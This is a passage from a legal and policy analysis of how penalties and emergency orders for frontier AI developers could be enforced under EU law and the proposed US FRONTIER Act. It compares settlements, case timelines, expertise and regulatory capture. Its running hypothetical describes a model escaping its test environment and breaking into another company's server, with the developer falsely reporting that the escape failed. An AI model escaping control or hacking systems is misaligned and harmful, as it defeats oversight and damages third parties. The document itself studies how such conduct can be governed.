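A start-up may not be able to afford a court case. Suppose the government seeks $1 million from a small developer that has only a 20% chance of losing but would have to spend $2 million on its defence. Fighting would cost it $2.2 million on average, so it would save money by paying the full penalty for something it probably didn't do. Under the FCC's procedure, it could instead ignore the order and hope that the government never sued, which might cost it less. If it pays, the agency's figure becomes final, just as it would in a single-body design.

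Judges can check settlements, but American judges don't check them very closely. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup because the bank neither admitted nor denied the accusations, and he felt he couldn't tell whether the deal was fair. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that he had asked for too much, because a judge should make sure that a settlement is legal, clear, fair and reasonable but doesn't need to establish whether the accusations are true.

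In Australia, a regulator and a company can propose an agreed penalty, but the judge must be satisfied that it is appropriate. The High Court confirmed in 2015 that judges may accept such proposals. In the Volkswagen case, the competition regulator (the ACCC) and the company agreed on A$75 million, and the judge raised it to A$125 million. Judges accept most agreed penalties, so the regulator still has a lot of influence, but both sides know that a judge might publicly reject a careless or overly generous deal.

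The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a judge to approve settlements. The US attorney general could settle with Halden before filing a case, and the public might see only a press release. If the case had already begun, a settlement could also keep a state from seeking a tougher result, because the state's lawsuit would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. Halden's lawyers would try to word the settlement so that it counted as such a decision.

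Congress could require a judge to approve any settlement above a certain amount. The government would first have to file a statement of the facts and explain how it chose the figure. The statement would matter most in a case about a model test. Other developers would want to know whether Halden paid because it hid the results or because the government thought its tests were badly designed, and they couldn't tell from the dollar amount alone.

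## How long cases take and who can stop a model meanwhile

Agencies often defend deciding their own cases by arguing that courts are too slow. When the SEC began sending many more cases to its own judges in 2014, its enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, listed faster decisions among the advantages, as Choi and Pritchard recount. Speed should matter even more in AI, where a developer may replace its model within months. The published figures support this argument less than one might expect, partly because much of the delay comes before there is a case to decide.

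### The investigation

In fiscal year 2018, the SEC took an average of 25 months to go from opening an inquiry to filing an enforcement action, against a target of 20 months, according to inspector general figures reported in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). By fiscal 2020 the median was 21.6 months, the shortest in five years, according to NAPA, a trade group for retirement plan advisers. Cases about financial fraud and misleading company disclosures, which are most like an accusation that Halden lied in a report, took longer, at 34 months on average.

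A case over a simple false statement can take much less time. The SEC charged Tesla's chief executive seven weeks after he tweeted misleadingly about taking the company private, and charged BMW over misleading sales figures within 12 months of opening its investigation. The agency chose these examples to show how fast it can act. The tweet was also public, whereas the proof that a developer's report is false is usually on the developer's own servers.

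The SEC's averages combine cases that went to its own judges with cases that went to court. Investigators probably spend at least a little longer preparing when they expect to face a jury, but these averages can't show whether they do.

### From the accusation to a decision

Zheng (2017) studied SEC cases against 220 companies and 264 managers in fiscal years 2011 to 2015 for a doctoral thesis, *A Tale of Two Courts*. In-house cases ended after about 12 days on average, and federal court cases after about 202.

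Zheng thinks the likely explanation for this 17-fold difference is that defendants settled 99% of the in-house cases and 83% of the court cases. A company often agrees to the terms before the SEC files anything, so an in-house case can open and close on the same day. The 12-day figure therefore doesn't show how long a judge needs to hear a defence.

The SEC's reports count only the cases its judges decided. For October 2015 to March 2017, its *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2017) gives a median time to a judge's initial decision of between 46 and 58 days. Most of these must have been easy cases, because trials before the judges typically did not begin until about four months after filing. Many probably involved companies that had stopped filing their accounts and had no real defence.

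The deadlines are a better guide to contested cases. Until 2016 the judges had up to 300 days to decide the most complex ones. Some of that speed came from limiting defendants' time to prepare. Defendants complained that they had too little, since the SEC had often investigated for more than a year before charging them. The SEC then let judges wait up to eight months before holding a hearing, and counted the deadline for a decision from when both sides had submitted their final arguments.

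In-house judges aren't always fast, either. An older SEC *Report on Administrative Proceedings* puts the median time to an initial decision at between 713 and 868 days from October 2000 to March 2002. The judges issued only about ten decisions every six months then, compared with 62 to 100 in the later period, so the mix of cases was probably different, but a case inside the agency could still take two years. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (2024) says no single answer fits every agency, because each has its own caseload, resources and type of work.

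The losing side can ask the SEC's commissioners to review the judge's decision. In the 2015–2017 reports, the median review took between 264 and 586 days. In the SEC's *Report on Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the median was 527 days, though the commissioners finished only two reviews in the six months it covers. The median wait from the end of the written arguments to the decision was 452 days.

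Contested court cases are also slow, though the trial may be short. The SEC sued the trading firm Avalon for market manipulation in March 2017, and a jury found the firm liable in November 2019 after a three-week trial (Avakian, 2020, *SEC Division of Enforcement 2020 Annual Report*). The rest of the 32 months was spent on preparation and argument. Volkswagen's case in Australia took about three years to reach a penalty, even though the company had agreed to pay one. In an extreme case, the SEC obtained its final judgment over the Stanford International Bank fraud more than 15 years after it sued (the law firm Debevoise, 2026).

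The European Commission can take just as long without a court. It opened proceedings against Google over its shopping service in November 2010 and fined it in June 2017. Qualcomm's case took two and a half years. Both cases required a detailed analysis of a market, which a case over a false report wouldn't, so the Commission's cases against companies that misled it during merger reviews are a closer comparison. The Commission accused Facebook in December 2016 and fined it €110 million five months later, after Facebook admitted the breach and gave up its right to a hearing. General Electric's case took 21 months from accusation to fine.

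### One false report under four designs

Suppose an engineer at Halden tells officials in March 2027 that one of the company's incident reports was false. Halden had reported that a model tried to leave its test environment and failed. The engineer says the model got out and broke into another company's server.

The timeline below assumes that the law in each design punishes a false incident report and that Halden fights the case as far as it can. It also assumes that the investigation takes 22 months under every design, which was the SEC's median in 2020, so Halden receives a formal accusation in January 2029.

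| Design | First decision | Months since March 2027 | Next ruling if Halden challenges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal separation | November 2029 | 32 | April 2031, from the agency's heads |
| Separate tribunal | September 2030 | 42 | September 2031, from the tribunal's members |
| Single-body design | October 2030 | 43 | Between January 2033 and December 2034, from the EU's General Court |
| Court-decided design | September 2031 | 54 | January 2033, from an appeals court |

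The dates for internal separation use the SEC's old 300-day limit for complex cases and the 527-day median for its latest reviews. The tribunal's judge gets 20 months, the time within which the Review Commission's judges closed 91% of complex workplace safety cases. The tribunal's members then get a year, assuming enough of them are in office to vote.

The single-body estimate uses General Electric's 21 months. The General Court's range runs from the 27 months it took over Intel's second fine to the average of about 50 months for competition appeals it decided in 2013. The court-decided estimate combines Avalon's 32 months with the 16 months of Volkswagen's appeal. After the jury's verdict, a judge might need several more months to set the penalty.

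Several of these figures come from a single case, so the one-month gap between the tribunal and the single-body design is not meaningful. The 22-month gap between the fastest and slowest designs probably reflects a real difference, but it doesn't mean that an agency will always be quick. If internal separation worked at the pace of the SEC's judges in 2001, Halden would wait until early 2031 for a first decision, only a few months sooner than in court.

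The length of the investigation affects the timing more than who decides the penalty. Every date in the table would be about 20 months earlier if officials investigated in seven weeks, as in the Tesla case, and a year later if they took 34 months. A legislature that wants faster penalties could therefore gain more by paying for more investigators and giving them quick access to logs than by taking the decision away from a court.

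The single-body design also loses its speed advantage if Halden keeps contesting the fine. The Commission would fine Halden 11 months before a court could, but the first independent judgment on that fine would come no earlier than the appeal ruling in the court-decided design, and perhaps two years after it. The early fine would still have some value because other developers would learn in 2030 what the Commission thinks the law requires, although they couldn't be sure that the courts agreed.

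Suppose Halden releases a major new model every four months. By the first decision, it would have released eight more models under the fastest design and thirteen under the slowest. Even with a seven-week investigation, internal separation would take about a year, enough time for Halden to release three more. A contested fine is therefore unlikely to protect the public from the model that escaped.

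### The EU's interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation on AI Act procedures, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

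Halden's false report could count as the breach, and the chance of another break-in could make the case urgent. If Halden had reported the escape honestly and followed every other rule, Article 5(3) wouldn't apply, however dangerous the model was. The Commission would instead have to use its separate power to require restrictions on a model that poses a serious systemic risk.

The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure and no deadline for the Commission to open proceedings or drop the measure. Halden could challenge the order in the General Court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, but the model would stay off the market unless the court agreed. Because the 21-day reply period and the right to see the file apply only to fines, a company facing the loss of its main product has fewer guaranteed rights than one facing a modest fine.

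Developers might also dispute whether the power is valid. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act, one covering arrangements for testing models and the other covering arrangements and safeguards for cases that could end in a fine. A developer could argue that neither lets the Commission give itself a new power to take a model off the market. The Commission would probably answer that urgent measures are part of running such a case. No court has ruled on this, and the first company to receive an order would have good reason to bring the question to court.

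### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The American power exists only in a bill. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is much more detailed than the EU's single paragraph and in some ways stricter with the government.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, this means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or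 serious crime without real human oversight.

If the Act were in force and the Secretary decided on March 15, 2027, that the escaped model could attack a power grid, the Secretary could serve Halden with a provisional order that took effect at once. The Secretary would normally have to warn Halden first and let it fix the problem, but could skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time.

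Halden has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing. If it waits until March 25, the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule by April 24. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 29, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order first. If Halden applied on the first day, the Secretary would have to rule by mid-April, and the provisional order would lapse a week later. After a lapse, the Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

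A final order issued on April 29 would last 90 days, until July 28. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. If Halden asked for the order to be lifted, the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the escaped model and any new model trained largely on its outputs, so Halden couldn't avoid the order by releasing its next model early. The order could also restrict development and use inside the company, which would avoid the doubt over whether EU law applies to incidents during testing.

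The Secretary would preside at the hearing and make the ruling. The bill lets the Secretary appoint a hearing officer to conduct the hearing, but doesn't require the officer to come from outside the department. The Secretary would have to show Halden all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the Secretary, who issued the order, would also judge whether that evidence was adequate. The federal rule that keeps investigators out of decisions doesn't cover agency heads, so it wouldn't exclude the Secretary, and it probably wouldn't apply to this kind of hearing anyway.

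No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. Halden could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days but would have no deadline for its ruling. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the court would have judged the risk differently.

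| | EU interim measure | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The European Commission | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What officials must find | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | An imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a breach |
| Maximum length | None stated | 45 days, then periods of up to 90 days |
| Hearing | The regulation provides for none | On request, with a ruling within 30 days |
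| Earliest full court challenge | After the order | After a final order |

The FRONTIER Act would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could conflict with the rival Homeland Security bill, which would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). If Congress passed both, officials could use the Homeland Security law against an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

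### Does a fast order make slow fines acceptable?

Either power would let officials stop Halden's model within days of deciding to, whereas the shortest time to a penalty in the table is 32 months. This removes the best speed-based argument for letting investigators set large fines. A legislature worried about dangerous models can let an official stop them quickly and still leave the penalty to a court or tribunal, as the FRONTIER Act does.

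The SEC has the opposite arrangement. After 2010 it could fine almost anyone in its own proceedings, but it still had to ask a federal court for emergency relief such as an asset freeze. In October 2019 it sued to stop the messaging company Telegram from delivering a new digital currency to buyers. The judge blocked the delivery after finding that the SEC was likely to prove its case, and Telegram later agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors, according to Avakian. Courts can therefore act before a trial, at least when the agency already has good evidence and knows when the harm will happen.

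That matters for breaches too small for an emergency order. Suppose Halden's escaped model had done $20 million of damage and might do the same again. The risk would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order. The US attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction while suing Halden over its false report. A judge might take weeks to grant one, but that would be much faster than a fine under any of the four designs.

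Speed is a better argument for letting an agency impose small fines during an investigation. If Halden refuses to hand over its server logs and officials have to sue over every refusal, the investigation could last for years. An agency that could impose a modest daily fine for missing documents would get them sooner, and it is rarely hard to tell whether a document arrived on time. The same argument doesn't justify letting the agency impose a €300 million fine for lying.

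A late penalty may also deter less. Halden's managers might care little about a fine that arrives in 2031, after they have sold their shares or moved to another company. Legislators could respond by raising fines or charging interest from the date of the breach. After the Supreme Court's *AT&T* ruling, though, an American agency would be wise to let the court award any interest.

The bigger worry is that an order could cost more than any fine. If the suspended model earns half of Halden's €10 billion turnover, a provisional order and a final order lasting 135 days in total would cost it about €1.8 billion in sales, six times the largest fine the Commission could impose. An official who suspects Halden of lying but can't fine it for years might be tempted to renew an order for longer than the danger justifies. The bill makes that harder by requiring a new finding every 90 days, but the same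 Secretary would make each finding and might not want to admit a mistake.

Congress could reduce this risk without slowing the first order. It could require the hearing officer to come from outside the Commerce Department and to publish a recommendation, with secrets removed, before the Secretary ruled. The officer could question the evaluators about the power grid tests and check whether Halden had fixed the flaw that let the model out. If the Secretary rejected the recommendation, the court in Washington could compare both sets of reasons. This would fit within the 30 days the bill already allows for the hearing if the government had a few qualified officers ready before the first emergency.

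## Where the expertise sits and who writes the rules

Another argument for letting investigators decide penalties is that they know the most, since few people can judge a test of a frontier model. What they learn in one case can also improve the rules and the penalties in the next.

Suppose AI Office staff investigated Halden and four of its competitors. They would learn how long a careful cyberattack test takes, which logs developers keep anyway, and how much a company saves by skipping repeat runs. A fine has to exceed that saving to deter anyone. The staff might also notice that a rule requiring developers to publish "all test results" would make the important ones hard to find among thousands of trial runs. A judge who mostly hears other kinds of cases, such as patent disputes and bankruptcies, would know only what the two sides presented about Halden.

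Much of this knowledge is still available if a court decides, because the agency still investigates, can still write rules, and can tell the judge how much developers save by skipping tests. But the judge may miss something the agency's staff would have spotted. How often that happens depends partly on how hard the judge is willing to work.

### Would a judge bother to look?

*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) presents a mathematical model of an official deciding whether to punish a suspect. The official can investigate, which takes effort but reveals the truth, or decide without investigating. The official wants to punish the guilty and clear the innocent, but may also get a career reward for every penalty, deserved or not. Independent judges get little or no such reward, while regulators' budgets and promotions may depend on finding breaches.

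Call the share of guilty suspects p, the value of a just decision b, the career reward a and the cost of investigating c. The official's average payoff per case is then:

- (1 − p)b for clearing everyone without looking
- a + pb for punishing everyone without looking
- b + pa − c for investigating and then deciding correctly

The table uses invented numbers. Four in ten suspects are guilty, and a just decision is worth 10.

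| Career reward per penalty | Clear everyone | Punish everyone | Investigate at a cost of 4.5 | Investigate at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an independent judge) | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 2 (a motivated regulator) | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 5 (an overmotivated regulator) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |

When an investigation costs 4.5, the judge clears everyone, the motivated regulator investigates, and the overmotivated regulator punishes everyone. An official investigates only if the reward is between 1.25 and 2.5, and a legislature would struggle to hit such a narrow range. If the cost rose above 4.8, no reward would lead to an investigation. If it fell to 2, all three officials would investigate.

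If officials punish every company or none, a company's conduct doesn't affect whether it is punished, so the threat of punishment gives it no reason to obey the law. In the model, an agency that fines every suspect therefore deters no better than one that fines none.

Glaeser and colleagues link the model to James Landis, who designed American securities regulation in the 1930s and became one of the first SEC commissioners. Landis doubted that courts were motivated enough to punish dishonest share dealing, and thought regulators could investigate more cheaply.

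The model is a poor fit for the design in which a court decides, because it assumes a judge in the continental European tradition who has to gather the facts personally. If the government sued Halden, the agency would already have done the investigation, and the judge would only have to understand it. The model also leaves out court review, which might restrain an overmotivated regulator. Its most useful lesson for AI is that easier access to information helps whoever decides. A duty to keep test logs in a standard form would reduce the work of learning the facts for an agency, a tribunal or a court, and specialised judges, like those in bankruptcy courts, could reduce it further.

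### Warsaw and Prague

Glaeser and colleagues illustrated the model with Poland and what became the Czech Republic, which both built stock markets from scratch after communism fell. Surveys rated the two countries' courts as similar in quality and well behind those of rich countries.

Poland created an independent securities commission in 1991. A company needed the commission's permission and a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public, and then had to report its finances every month. The commission could discipline brokers without suing them, and a broker who objected had to go to court. In 1994, despite the finance ministry's opposition, the commission took away the brokerage licence of Bank Śląski, one of the largest Polish banks, after evidence that the bank had favoured insiders when allocating shares.

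The Czechs left supervision to an office in the finance ministry that took little interest in it, and companies had to report only once a year. Fund managers and company bosses used this freedom to sell shares or assets cheaply to businesses they secretly controlled, which became known as tunnelling. Between 1991 and 1998, 136 private companies sold shares to the public for the first time in Warsaw, not counting privatisations, and none did in Prague. Hungary, whose rules fell between Poland's and the Czechs', had five new private companies on its exchange.

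Neither country relied mainly on judges, so Poland's success doesn't show that regulators do better than judges. Both supervisors could write regulations, revoke licences and impose fines. The Polish supervisor was independent, had a single task and had much better information. The Czech office had most of the same legal powers but hardly used them, so combining the jobs achieved little without a reason to do them. The Polish supervisor also had more power to punish brokers without a lawsuit, which may have helped, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the monthly reports.

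Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one real comparison and that other explanations are possible. The Czech government had put more than a thousand companies on the exchange through mass privatisation, and many of them barely traded. In 1998 the Czech market was still larger than Poland's relative to the economy, at 24% of GDP against 14%. Neither country had the experienced judges that a frontier developer would face in Washington or Luxembourg.

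### Making policy one case at a time

An agency that decides cases can also make policy through them, which the Supreme Court allowed in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). While the SEC was considering a plan to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, although no rule had forbidden the purchases and it didn't accuse the managers of fraud. The Court sent the case back in 1943 because the SEC had relied on old court rulings that didn't support its decision. The SEC then reached the same result from its own experience of reorganisations, and this time the Court upheld it.

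The Court preferred agencies to write rules in advance where they could, but recognised that an agency can't foresee every problem and may know too little about one to write a sensible rule. It therefore left the choice between writing a rule and deciding case by case mainly to the "informed discretion of the administrative agency". Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that the managers had broken no law that existed when they bought the shares. The managers lost a profit but paid no penalty. Courts have since been stricter about requiring fair warning when an agency wants to punish someone.

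Critics call this approach **regulation by enforcement**. They complain that companies learn what the law requires only when the agency accuses somebody of breaking it, and that competitors who aren't party to the case have no chance to comment. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made this complaint about the SEC. In July 2022 it asked the agency for rules on how securities law applies to digital tokens. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating without registration, and in December it refused to write the rules. The SEC argued that existing law, including a test from 1946, already covered most tokens.

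An appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the SEC hadn't properly explained its refusal to write the rules Coinbase had requested, but it didn't order the agency to write them. The next month, under new leadership, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. More than two and a half years after Coinbase's request, the industry had neither a rule nor a final judgment. A rule would have been harder to abandon than the lawsuit, because repealing it would have required a public process.

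The Coinbase lawsuit was in a federal court, so leaving penalties to judges doesn't prevent regulation by enforcement. But with judges deciding, the first ruling on the agency's legal theory comes from someone outside the agency, unlike when one body both investigates and sets penalties.

The case for working this way is strongest in a field that changes quickly. In 2023, a detailed rule about AI agents escaping from their test environments would have been guesswork. An agency enforcing a broad duty, such as a duty to manage serious risks, could apply it to the escapes of summer 2026 without first writing a rule about them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended roughly this order for frontier AI, in which policymakers start mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers apply them, and move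 towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give developers less certainty than rules and cost more to enforce. Their advice also assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty. The second assumption is reasonable for Google but less so for a start-up. Under broad principles, whoever decides the first cases also settles much of what the law requires, so it matters more that the official who brings a case doesn't decide it.

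### Who decides what the law means

Under a 1984 ruling, *Chevron*, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they can still give weight to the agency's view, especially where it rests on technical knowledge.

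The ruling didn't change how courts review an agency's findings of fact. Congress can still tell an agency to define a term or fill in details, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

Suppose a federal AI agency decided its own cases and ruled that Halden had conveyed a "false impression" by leaving out weak test results. Before 2024, an appeals court might have accepted that reading of the phrase as reasonable. Now the court would interpret the phrase itself, though it would still defer to the agency's finding on whether the tests were sound. Expertise is therefore still some reason to let an agency decide its own cases when the dispute is about technical facts, but much less of a reason when it is about what the law means.

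The FRONTIER Act relies on express instructions to write rules, which are safer after *Loper Bright*. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, after public comment. They would cover minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and what counts as a "substantial modification" to a model or a "material" one to a framework. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Since the Under Secretary couldn't impose penalties, the office would have to make policy in advance rather than through a case against Halden.

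### The code and its referee

In the EU, the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the AI Act, but most developers will look first to the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts led it, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not, as Christoph notes. The AI Office now judges whether developers meet the duties that the code interprets.

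Companies that don't sign can expect more information requests and will have to explain their methods in more detail. The same officials may handle both guidance and penalties. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes the AI Office's original structure, in which one unit coordinated the regulatory approach and handled investigations and sanctions.

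Suppose Halden hadn't signed the code and had tested its model for dangerous abilities in its own way. Officials who had spent a year on the code might judge Halden's method by how far it departed from the code's, rather than by whether it met the Act's duty to assess risks. They could then fine Halden for not following a document that was optional. This differs somewhat from the bias that worries critics of the FTC, because the officials could be open-minded about the facts and still be attached to their own reading of the law.

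The officials' involvement is useful, though, because hearing developers argue over drafts is a good way to learn which tests are practical. A regulator that kept its investigators away from all guidance would lose that knowledge. It would lose less if someone who hadn't worked on the code reviewed each proposed fine, and if the Commission had to explain why a developer's alternative fell short of the Act itself. If a case showed that the code was unclear, the Commission could also ask for a revision before punishing the next company over the same point.

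### Thirty-six people

The knowledge argument assumes that the regulator has the relevant expertise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a late September New York Times article that also put the safety unit at about 40 staff and described its enforcement expertise as still being developed.

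Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Comparing 36 with 160 exaggerates the gap, since supervision also needs people who don't evaluate models. The two units that deal with compliance and the risks of advanced models have 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, puts the expansion at 38 people, probably counting the same recruitment. If the Commission filled every post, the two units would have about 110 people, though some would work on other parts of the Act, such as AI systems built into the largest online platforms.

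The EU AI Office has had problems with both money and recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI institute started with, and reported that at least two people moved from the office to the institute in 2025. The institute's chair said that freedom from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy had helped it recruit. If EU legislators want expert decisions, changing how the office hires might therefore help more than changing who decides penalties.

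### Experts that several deciders can use

An agency doesn't have to employ every expert it needs, and outside experts can also serve a court or tribunal. The EU's regulation on evaluations, in force since August 10 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives the European Commission three ways to find outside experts. It can publish a call and keep a standing list of applicants, use the EU's ordinary purchasing procedures, or directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 members and first met this summer.

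However, these experts aren't fully independent of the case. The Commission must check their ties to developers and consider whether it has hired them for evaluations before, but neither check excludes a panel member who voted for the alert that started the investigation. A developer that objects to an expert must prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert lacks the required independence or expertise.

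Halden would also have no right to see the panel's internal documents. The Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, but it wouldn't have to disclose a memo in which a panel member doubted the test. A court that appointed its own expert could give both sides the full report and let them question the expert.

The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would be another source of expertise. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire one, so Halden might be exempt despite its €10 billion turnover. A verifier could see unredacted records at any time and hire specialists for parts of the work. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

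Unlike a judge or a newly hired expert, a verifier would know Halden's systems long before any dispute. Its reports could inform an emergency order, and its staff could testify at a trial. But Halden would choose and pay the verifier, so the verifier might hesitate to anger it. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Until verifiers have a track record, a decision-maker should treat a favourable report from one much like a report from Halden's own consultants.

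### What the decider has to know

Whoever decides Halden's case doesn't need to be a technical expert, because witnesses can provide most of the expertise. Government evaluators can rerun the cyberattack tests and explain the results, Halden's engineers can describe the test setup, and a security specialist can say whether the model's advice would have worked.

The decider needs to know enough to choose between experts who disagree. They need to understand that a badly built test can understate what a model can do, and to ask about discarded runs and what a hacker could do without the model. A careful judge could learn this from a neutral adviser in a few weeks. American federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they rarely do, and the EU's General Court can order an expert report. Jurors don't need to know anything about AI to decide whether Halden's manager lied.

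An emergency order needs more expertise inside the deciding body, because the Secretary may have to act before Halden's engineers can point out mistakes in the evaluators' work. Someone on the Secretary's staff who hadn't run the tests would have to check for those mistakes.

The penalty amount is harder for a judge to decide because it depends on comparisons with other companies. An agency could solve this by giving the court a written estimate of what Halden saved and what similar breaches have cost others, and Halden could dispute that estimate. The Commission can make those comparisons from its own files, but it has never fined an AI developer, so it doesn't yet have much advantage over a judge.

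The people who write the rules also need to learn from each case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Justice Department's lawyers might discover in Halden's case that nobody can apply the criteria for a substantial modification, and the Under Secretary, who works in another department, might never hear about it. Congress could require the attorney general to report to the Under Secretary after every case, including those that settled and those the Justice Department decided not to bring.

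## Which design best resists capture

Officials who talk to developers all year learn a great deal from them, but the developers also get many chances to influence the officials. A company under investigation usually wants a sound case dropped. A government may want the same for a company it favours, but it may also want a weak case brought against a company it dislikes. Separating the officials who investigate from those who decide makes it harder to push a weak case through, but it can also make it easier to block a sound one.

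Suppose any one body has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, whatever the others do. If one agency both investigates and decides the case, Halden's friends have a 10% chance of getting a sound case dropped, and its political enemies have a 10% chance of getting Halden fined for nothing. If a separate tribunal decides the case, Halden's enemies must win over both bodies, so their chance falls to 1%. Its friends need to win over only one, so their chance rises to 19%.

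Interest groups, like governments, might want a weak case brought against a developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the economic interests of teachers, lawyers, healthcare providers and media companies, and that a central AI regulator could end up serving them. A separate decider would protect developers from these groups as it would from a hostile government.

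### Splitting the evidence between two officials

Dividing regulatory work in the right way makes it harder to block a sound case. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, the economists Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed that when regulators would trade favours with the company they oversee, dividing tasks and sources of information among several of them can limit the damage. A legislature can't watch its officials all the time, but it can divide the information in advance so that no official knows enough to trade away a whole case.

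In a simplified example, two pieces of evidence may exist against Halden: the outside testers' logs, and an email in which the manager tells a colleague to leave out the bad results. The fine is F₁ if officials report only one piece and F₂ if they report both. Either piece alone shows that the report was false, and the second adds little, so the example uses invented fines of €100 million for F₁ and €120 million for F₂.

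An official who has found both pieces can save Halden €120 million by hiding them, and can ask for a favour worth up to that much. The favour could be a bribe or a well-paid job two years later. To keep this official honest, the state has to make honesty worth at least F₂, through pay, promotion or the fear of getting caught.

Now suppose one official looks for the logs and another looks for the email, and Halden knows what both have found but neither official knows what the other has found. If the second official has found nothing, hiding the logs saves Halden all of F₁, or €100 million. If the second official is going to report the email, hiding the logs saves only F₂ − F₁, or €20 million. An official who wants to be sure Halden will accept can therefore ask for no more than €20 million. The state can keep both officials honest for €40 million in total, a third of the earlier figure.

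The result holds only if officials make what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the company would accept whatever it privately knows. An official might instead gamble on asking for more. If there is an even chance that the other official has found nothing, asking for €100 million would bring in €50 million on average, more than a certain €20 million. The state would then have to make honesty worth €50 million to each official, so the split would save it very little. But most corrupt officials would probably be cautious, because a company that turns down an offer can report it.

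The protection also disappears if the two officials work together. Once they share what they have found, they can together ask for €120 million, as one official could. This is a real risk in AI because the few people who can evaluate a frontier model often know each other.

The split can even make capture harder to prevent when a case needs both pieces of evidence. To penalise a knowing falsehood under the FRONTIER Act, a prosecutor might need the logs to prove that the report was false and the email to prove that the manager knew it. Neither piece alone would then support a penalty, so F₁ is zero. If each official knows that the other has found something, each can block the penalty by withholding evidence and can ask for €120 million. The state then has to make honesty worth that much to two people instead of one. EU law also punishes negligence, so one piece of evidence would more often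 be enough there.

Splitting the work also makes it easier to avoid blame. If Halden's case collapses, the investigators can say that the prosecutors lost their nerve, and the prosecutors can say that the investigators gathered too little evidence. Alexander Hamilton made a similar complaint in 1788 about shared executive power, which he wrote "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the passage in the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

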